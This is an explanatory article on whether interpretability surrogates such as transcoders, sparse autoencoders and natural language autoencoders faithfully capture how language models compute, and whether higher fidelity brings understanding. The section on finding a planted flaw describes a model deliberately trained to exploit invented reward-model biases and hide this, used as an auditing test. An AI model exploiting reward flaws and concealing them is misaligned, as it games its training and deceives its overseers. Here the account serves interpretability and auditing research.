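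The two kinds of surrogate also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included general features for present-tense verbs in lists, along with features for words about selling. Inhibiting the verb features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, so the model appears to use those features. The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb features and made the answer look like pure memorisation. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers accept that the CLT could be right in this case.

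*Cross-Layer TopK* partly supports the idea that CLTs shift work to early layers. When all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base shared a budget of 360 features per token, layer 3 received 13.8, more than expected from its low reconstruction error. But layer 16, one of the hardest to reconstruct, received the most, at 14.4, so the bias towards early layers doesn't always dominate.

One proposed remedy is to calculate the penalty by adding up the lengths of a feature's outputs at each layer, so that each further layer increases the penalty about as much as another feature would. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how features were distributed over the layers, so the penalty's formula may be only part of the cause.

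### Memorised and unfamiliar inputs

A single-layer transcoder can also use the wrong mechanism. Olah trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. The faithful solution uses two features per number, one for positive values and one for negative values. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. At a repetition rate of 5%, the transcoder learned a feature that detected p and produced the whole answer at once.

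The original layer does not treat p specially, so the transcoder had memorised something the original had not. This required both a repeated input and a penalty on active features. Recognising p takes one active feature instead of three, so memorising it reduces the penalty.

The difference appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose the memorising feature has activation x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 and writes that amount to each of the first three outputs. At p it gives the correct answer, (1, 1, 1). If x₁ rises to 1.1, the original's first three outputs are (1.1, 1, 1), but this feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), because each output depends on inputs that should not affect it.

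Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match these sensitivities too. The Jacobian J of a layer is the table of how much each output changes per unit change in each input. Comparing two full tables would be very expensive for a large model, so the method compares their effects on random directions v:

penalty = average of ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

In the toy problem this removed the memorising feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. In the x² example, the same method would train the surrogate to have the right slope. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because their features share neurons, which blurs the Jacobian. A transcoder might also learn to match the sensitivities with features that are barely active. Olah presents the note as preliminary, and its results don't show how often transcoders for language models memorise in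 this way.

In 2023, before transcoders came into use, Friedman and colleagues found that simplified versions of transformers could approximate the originals well on training data but behave differently on new kinds of input. Ameisen and colleagues accept that a CLT could do the same even with zero error on its training data. They hope to limit the risk by training on varied text and by matching every layer instead of only the final output. Neither precaution helped in the Boolean network, whose CLT matched both layers on every possible input of the intended kind.

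### Several circuits for one behaviour

The discussion so far has assumed that the original network has one mechanism, which the surrogate either matches or misses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards of evidence. They borrow the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values is consistent with the data.

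They trained networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the logical function XOR. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler operations, for example:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

In one strategy, Méloux and colleagues looked for parts of the network that reproduced its behaviour by themselves, then interpreted those parts. Many parts reproduced it without errors, and a single part could have several valid interpretations. In the other strategy, they started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network that carried out its steps. They tested each match by setting an intermediate step of the algorithm to the value it would have for another input, making the corresponding change in the network, and comparing the outputs. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches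 for both, each in several places.

So an intervention test can rule out a surrogate, as in the Boolean example, but surrogates with different mechanisms may still pass the same test. More varied interventions would presumably rule out some of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest either adopting stricter criteria or no longer requiring a unique explanation and instead judging an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the network.

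Large networks may be less ambiguous in some cases. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for alternative circuits in real language models and found them common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, but less common when it was high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that circuits with different parts can carry out the same computation, so two different circuits aren't always competing explanations.

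The tests themselves can also mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits and checked whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also did better on new examples. On a task about comparing numbers, the higher-scoring circuit did worse in 4.4% of pairs when the removed parts received values from other inputs, and in 53.4% when they were set to zero. But in a set of comparisons on another task, zeros gave a lower error rate (3.9%) than averages (33.9%).

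### Whether the effects of features add up

Explanations built from features usually rely on the assumption that the features' effects can be combined. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested how far this holds in the original models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position and removed various subsets of them, leaving everything else in place, including the SAE's error term. They measured the effect on a behaviour, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form.

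Ma and colleagues measured 384 subsets per prompt. They fitted a formula to 256 of them and tested it on the other 128. The formula gives each feature a fixed effect and adds up the effects. Their main measure, SAR₁, is the fraction of the variation in behaviour that the best formula of this kind leaves unexplained.

SAR₁ can be low even when there is a considerable interaction between features. For example, a behaviour score might be 0 with neither of two features, 2 with only the first, 3 with only the second and 9 with both. Adding the separate effects gives 5 for both together, so the features reinforce each other by 4. The best additive formula gives −1, 3, 4 and 8, and is wrong by 1 each time. Since the scores have a variance of 11.25, SAR₁ is 1/11.25, or about 0.09.

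Across six behaviours in each of three models, the main experiments found a typical SAR₁ between about 0.015 and 0.08. The additive formula ranked the test subsets almost correctly, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for each pair of features raised the average correlation to 0.996. The SAE's features also combined more simply than randomly rotated versions of the same directions, which suggests that the dictionary reflects something about how the model computes.

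The additive formula was much worse at predicting the effects of adding features to steer a model than of removing them. For combinations of 16 steering features in Llama 3.1 8B, its ranking of the effects on exam accuracy had a correlation of 0.59 with the measured ranking, or 0.78 when the formula included pairs of features. The good results for removal came from formulas fitted to hundreds of measured combinations. As the two-feature example shows, predictions based on measuring each feature's effect separately could be less accurate.

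Ma and colleagues also tested whether better reconstruction goes with better predictions of joint edits. They compared six SAEs for one layer of Gemma 3 1B, with 1,800 measurements for each of three behaviours. Sign error is how often the additive formula wrongly predicts whether an edit will raise or lower the behaviour score. Selection regret is how much is lost by choosing the subset that the formula ranks highest instead of the best one. The table gives their correlations with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and with SAR₁:

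| Behaviour | FVU and sign error | SAR₁ and sign error | FVU and regret | SAR₁ and regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Verb agreement | −0.11 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Identifying an indirect object | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Reconstruction error was almost useless for identifying where the predictions would fail. SAR₁ did better, partly because it measures the same formula's errors on the same test subsets. The study covers one layer of one small model and doesn't compare a surrogate's responses with the original's. It does show that a more accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee more predictable edits.

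### The case that surrogates are faithful enough

Surrogates may still be useful for studying mechanisms despite these results. The Boolean network and the absolute-value layer show what can go wrong but don't establish how often. In a language model with varied inputs, a lookup table would need far more entries, which may push a surrogate towards the model's real steps. Matching every layer also rules out many alternatives that would give the same final output.

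Researchers don't have to trust the surrogate as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues use attribution graphs mainly to form specific hypotheses, such as that feature A activates feature B and so makes a certain word more likely, which they then test by intervening in the original model. If the test succeeds, the evidence comes from the original model's behaviour, so the surrogate only has to be accurate enough to help researchers form useful hypotheses. The correlation of 0.72 indicates that it often is. This defence of the surrogate is strongest for effects a few layers apart and weaker for long chains, where Ameisen and colleagues found much poorer predictions. Researchers may also miss steps that the graph leaves out, because they only test hypotheses drawn from the graph.

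Several groups have re-implemented the method, and according to an overview on Neuronpedia they reproduced many of the original findings. The findings are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one team's software, but surrogates of the same kind could share biases. Comparing a surrogate's mechanism with one that researchers found by other means is more informative.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* makes such a comparison. Given a prompt like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small has to complete the second year with two digits greater than 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behavior to particular MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on the same model, built an attribution graph for that prompt, and examined the graph's most influential features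 on about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years.

The graph did lead to relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study. The most influential features tended to promote large numbers, and in ordinary text they were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. One even responded to a later date in Roman numerals.

But the features differed in detail from the known neurons. The top feature for the answer "18" strongly favoured years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was exactly 11, which seems closer to a lookup than a comparison. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, and a fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones.

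Goodfire suggests that choosing features from many prompts instead of one might give a cleaner circuit. It measured each feature's direct effect on the output separately, which leaves out how the features work together. Goodfire ran no interventions, so the comparison shows that the CLT found the right kind of computation in roughly the right place, but not that its features respond to changes as the original neurons do.

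## Whether higher fidelity brings understanding

A person who understands a network should be able to do more than match its behaviour with a surrogate, and there are four main ways to test for this. Researchers ask whether an explanation helps someone to

- predict how the network will behave on a new input, or after a change to an old one
- control its behaviour by changing the parts that the explanation names
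- find a flaw that somebody planted in it
- prove that its accuracy can't fall below a certain level.

A study can show that fidelity brings understanding only if it compares surrogates of different fidelity and uses one of these tests on each. Few studies do this, and most examine a single surrogate, so they can show whether fidelity and understanding occurred together but not whether understanding rises with fidelity.

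### Matching the network's own steps

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, because its internal steps lead from the input to the output. They call the idealised form of this explanation the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker, since it requires only the same outputs.

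A hybrid surrogate can meet this definition too easily, because its error terms restore every activation whatever the features are. The lookup table that imitated the small Boolean network would meet it even without error terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to describe the algorithm the network uses, but their formula does not require this.

Their account supplies part of what is missing by linking understanding to compression. They hold that a person understands a set of observations if a shorter description lets the person reproduce them or predict new ones. Compression isn't enough by itself, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. But requiring compression does exclude error terms. In Gemma 3 4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 numbers per token, the error terms for one layer and a 100-token prompt come to 256,000 numbers, and they don't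 predict the errors on the next prompt.

The programme also depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. Where this is false, even a surrogate with exactly the right mechanism would not help people understand the network.

### Replacing features with their written explanations

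Most measures of the interpretable share count a feature as readable if it has a plausible description. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested whether such descriptions contain enough information to run the model:

1. They trained a transcoder for the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on each token.
2. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature from passages that activate it.
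3. Llama 3 8B read each explanation along with a new passage and predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how active the feature would be on the last token.
4. The predictions replaced the transcoder's real activations, and Pythia ran with the resulting MLP output.

Llama predicted far too many strong activations, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled each feature's predictions to roughly match the distribution of its true activations. This set most of the predictions to zero.

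The transcoder alone raised Pythia's loss to that of an early version trained on 25% of the data. When explanations replaced all the features, the loss matched that of a version trained on 10% to 15%. Paulo and Belrose got about the same loss by setting the output to zero, so a predictor that always predicted that every feature was inactive would have done almost as well. They describe the rewritten model as slightly better than this zero baseline in one passage and statistically similar to it in another. When they chose which features to rewrite at random instead of starting with the best-explained ones, the result was worse than the zero baseline.

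The explanations were too vague about when a feature is inactive. Using them, Llama correctly ruled out about 80% of the inactive features on average. With 32,736 inactive features per token, that leaves about 6,500 false positives. If Llama also recognised 80% of the 32 active features, only about 26 of its roughly 6,570 positive predictions would be right, or 0.4%. Tests of feature descriptions usually hide this problem because they use equal numbers of active and inactive examples.

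In the experiment, the loss rose as explanations replaced more of the transcoder. The experiment tested prediction, with a language model as the reader, on one layer of a small model. The result also depended on the rescaling, since the rewritten model did beat zero when the target was the true distribution of activations. Longer explanations and a stronger reader might also do better. Even so, a transcoder feature that counts fully towards the interpretable share can have a description that is little help in predicting when it is active.

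### Translating activations into English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary English in place of a dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the language model they want to explain. The verbaliser receives an activation h in the place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only that text and estimates the activation. Training minimises

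‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

Both copies start by learning from summaries that Claude wrote, which is enough to explain 30% to 40% of the variance. After full training, they explained 60% to 80% for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, leaving 20% to 40% as the error term. The text acts as an interpretable channel, but the two copies that write and read it are opaque.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly, so a good reconstruction doesn't require the text to be true. Suppose a layer has only two possible activations, and the verbaliser correctly writes "cats" for one and "dogs" for the other. If it swapped the words and the reconstructor learned the swap, the reconstruction would be equally good, but every description would be false. The reconstruction score doesn't prevent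 such a swap, though the early training on summaries and a penalty for drifting from their style make it less likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the claims that NLAs make about the input text, because these can be compared with the text itself, unlike claims about the model's own reasoning. They found false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

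The text's ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. Paraphrasing the text, reordering its points or translating it into French reduced the variance explained only a little, so the two copies probably hadn't developed a private code. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

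*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a score with a built-in null baseline:

corrected score = (match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

The match is the cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction. The chance match is the average similarity across mismatched pairs of activations and reconstructions. If the match is 0.9 and the chance match is 0.8, the corrected score is only 0.5.

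### Better reconstruction and usefulness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plotted scores on five tests of informativeness against the variance explained during training for each of the three Claude models. Within each model, scores generally rose as the variance explained increased, though sometimes only slightly. On one test, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. When the three models are compared, the NLA for Opus 4.6 explained the least variance but did best on four of the five tests, which may be due to differences between the models themselves.

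Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give the most direct evidence on whether fidelity and usefulness rise together. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B with four recipes, ran each recipe three times, and scored the results throughout 500 rounds of training. Every score improved greatly in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving but the scores diverged:

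| Task for a reader of the NLA's text | After round 100 |
|---|---|
| Guess a secret word that the model has learned never to say | Kept improving for most of training |
| Notice a concept that researchers injected into the activations | Kept improving for most of training |
| Tell whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Roughly flat |
| Guess the age of a blog's author | Roughly flat |
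| Name a plausible method behind a mathematical answer | Declined |
| Guess the period in which a book was written | Declined |

Early in training, the text became more useful as reconstruction improved, but later gains in reconstruction were a poor guide to how useful the text was. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that in the flat cases the activations may lack the information. In the declining cases the information was evidently available at first, and training may have replaced it with text that helped reconstruction more.

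Quoting the input can help reconstruction without explaining anything. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the input, and it explained 64% of the variance. An NLA that received activations from 12 positions explained about 80%. Its text repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the input on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA, so much of that 80% could come from words the reader already has. This NLA didn't do clearly worse on most of the tasks, so the quoting had not yet made it less useful.

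However, NLAs do more than repeat the input text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one NLA to three fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a different secret word. The input text was identical, but the NLA gave three different answers, so the difference must have come from the activations.

To make the text more truthful, Bazzani and Mossing added 50 rounds of training in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised false ones. The share of true claims rose substantially, with some loss of sensitivity to injected concepts. When they applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the text contained fewer false claims, mainly because it became vague.

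### Predicting what would change an answer

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test of prediction. An automated system looks for surprising behaviour in language models and then edits the prompt to find out what affects it. In one case a model misstated the range of a function, and renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often it did so. The test then presents claims that an edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the system selected each of them for testing.

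Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate how likely each edit was to change the behaviour. In one condition it read only the transcript. In the others it could also make five queries with a tool that reads activations, such as an NLA. The tools did not improve its estimates, although all of them had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models. The experiment only compared having a tool with having none, so it doesn't show whether a more faithful tool would have helped.

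### Controlling a model through its concepts

If an explanation names the right parts, changing them should change the behaviour as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a poem. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's text suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text's theme from rabbits to mice, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The edit worked about half the time, though some of the successful lines were odd. This is evidence that the text captured something the model uses, but it comes from one NLA at one level of fidelity.

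Steerling-8B is a stronger test, since Guide Labs designed its concepts as controls. During pretraining, concept contribution, the share of each logit that comes from concepts instead of the error term, rose from 0.62 to 0.85. Madsen and colleagues then tested a late checkpoint by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state while the model wrote. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for the quality of the text. The combined measure is the harmonic mean,

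2 / (1/concept + 1/quality)

which is low if either score is low. The averages over 72 random concepts were:

| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Late pretraining, concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Late pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

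At the late checkpoint, steering made the concept more prominent than a prompt did, but it damaged the text so much that prompting had the better combined score. About a third of the concepts didn't become active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues say both problems arose because training had not included injected concepts, so the model had no way to respond to them. A high concept contribution to the logits didn't prevent these problems, because it describes what concepts do in normal use, and steering is an unusual change.

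Their remedy was to train for steering directly. During mid-training, a further 150 billion tokens, they inserted four short phases in which they injected concepts at positions where the text really expresses them. Two extra losses applied in these phases:

L_respond = −average of log(activation of the injected concept)
L_express = −average of log(probability of words typical of the concept)

The first falls as the model registers the concept, and the second falls as the model becomes more likely to use words associated with it. In an ablation trained on 10 billion tokens, adding these phases raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189 and barely changed the model's results on other benchmarks.

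The full mid-trained model scored 1.148, well above the earlier 1.020 but just below what prompting achieved on the earlier checkpoint. Its concept contribution was 0.876. The comparison with prompting is incomplete because Madsen and colleagues list no prompting score for the mid-trained model, which may also follow prompts better than the earlier checkpoint. For an earlier Guide Labs test, *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reported a combined score of 0.997 with steering and 0.029 without it, but it also did not compare steering with prompting.

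None of this is a controlled test of whether a higher share improves control. Madsen and colleagues measured steering at the end of pretraining and again after mid-training, when the data, training schedule and losses had all changed. The ablation does isolate one cause, which was training the model while steering it.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

An explanation can also look convincing when there is nothing to understand. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. At the usual threshold of 5%, about 10 out of 200 tests on pure noise will look significant.

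The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after randomizing all its weights. For 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple classifier using the activations also distinguished positive reviews from negative ones better than chance, although the network had learned nothing about either.

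Correcting for the number of tests is enough to deal with the correlations. The classifier is harder to deal with, because even a random network turns different words into different activations, and a classifier can detect words such as "awful" from them. The activations do contain this information, but the network has only passed it on from its input.

The same goes for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores for how well features can be described fail to separate trained networks from random ones. A feature that responds to one particular word is easy to describe in either kind of network. High scores therefore don't show that an SAE has found anything the network learned, though some of its features in a trained network may well correspond to learned concepts.

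*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and reporting the difference. If a classifier is 80% accurate on a trained network and 65% on a random one, where guessing would give 50%, the trained network's advantage is 15 points over the random network rather than 30 over guessing. In the paper's tests on classifiers of this kind, the comparison removed some false findings and made many remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained copy, depending on what they want to rule out. Causal methods, which change the network and observe the effect, don't fully protect against false findings either, since circuit searches and other such methods have produced explanations for random networks too.

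These tests vary whether the network has learned anything and don't address the surrogate's fidelity directly. They are still relevant to fidelity because a measure that gives the same score when there is nothing to understand can't be evidence of understanding.

### Hypotheses that survived a test

Some surrogate explanations have done well in tests on the original model. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and its attribution graph includes a feature for Texas as an intermediate step. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recounts that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong about that step, the model would probably have answered something else.

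NLAs also helped find a flaw that nobody had planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The NLA's text kept describing the user as a Russian speaker, even before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The researchers could inspect the data themselves, so the discovery doesn't depend on every claim in the NLA's text being true.

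In both cases, a surrogate of imperfect fidelity led to a correct hypothesis, so understanding one behaviour doesn't require a complete surrogate. Single cases can't show how much a better surrogate would add to that understanding. In Anthropic's perturbation tests, larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but didn't predict the effects of changes any better.

### Finding a planted flaw

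Auditing a deliberately flawed model is a fairer test than a selected case because the right answer is known. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal this. An auditor succeeds by discovering the root cause, which is that the model has learned about these biases and acts on them.

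In an earlier round, AI agents found the flaw when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the invented study. So the features did help, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the SAE may have worked mainly as a search engine for documents that revealed the flaw.

In a new audit, they used the SAE and the NLA, both trained on general text. Agents with the NLA could identify the root cause without access to the flawed model's training data, but the SAE did not reliably help agents do so. The SAE had features for single biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they did well with search alone, and the NLA added nothing.

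Two design choices favoured the NLA. The NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, so it already contained some information about the invented study. The researchers also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it.

The audit compares tools, not levels of fidelity. There is some indirect evidence on fidelity, since the NLA's text mentioned the hidden goal more often as training went on, apart from an unexplained spike about halfway. But an NLA for a later layer named particular biases without ever mentioning reward models, so the choice of layer mattered a great deal for this flaw.

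### Compact proofs

Proving a bound on a network's accuracy is the strictest of the four tests, and the only one in which the opaque channel automatically counts against the explanation. Running the network on every possible input proves a perfect bound but provides no understanding. The aim is therefore a compact proof, which takes much less computation to check because it relies on an explanation of how the network works.

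For an additive hybrid, let w be the difference between the output weights of the right answer and those of its closest rival. The right answer wins if w·h is positive. Since h = ĥ + e,

w·h ≥ w·ĥ − ‖w‖ × ‖e‖

The first term on the right comes from the readable features. The second is the worst the error term could do, given its length. Suppose w has length 1, and the features favour the right answer by 4 on 80 of 100 possible inputs and by 1.5 on the other 20. The guaranteed accuracy depends on how tightly the proof can limit the error:

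| Proven limit on the length of e | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0% |

The network may be right on all 100 inputs in every row, but the proof can't count those correct answers because it must assume that an unexplained part always points in the most harmful direction. It also can't compute e separately for each input, as a local replacement model does, because that would require running the network on every input.

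Jason Gross and colleagues tried this approach in 2024 on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Unlike most work on fidelity and understanding, their study varied the quality of the explanation and measured the result. They compared 102 proof strategies and found that a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound. The main obstacle was small, unstructured errors. A proof can only bound these one by one, and their worst cases add up through the network.
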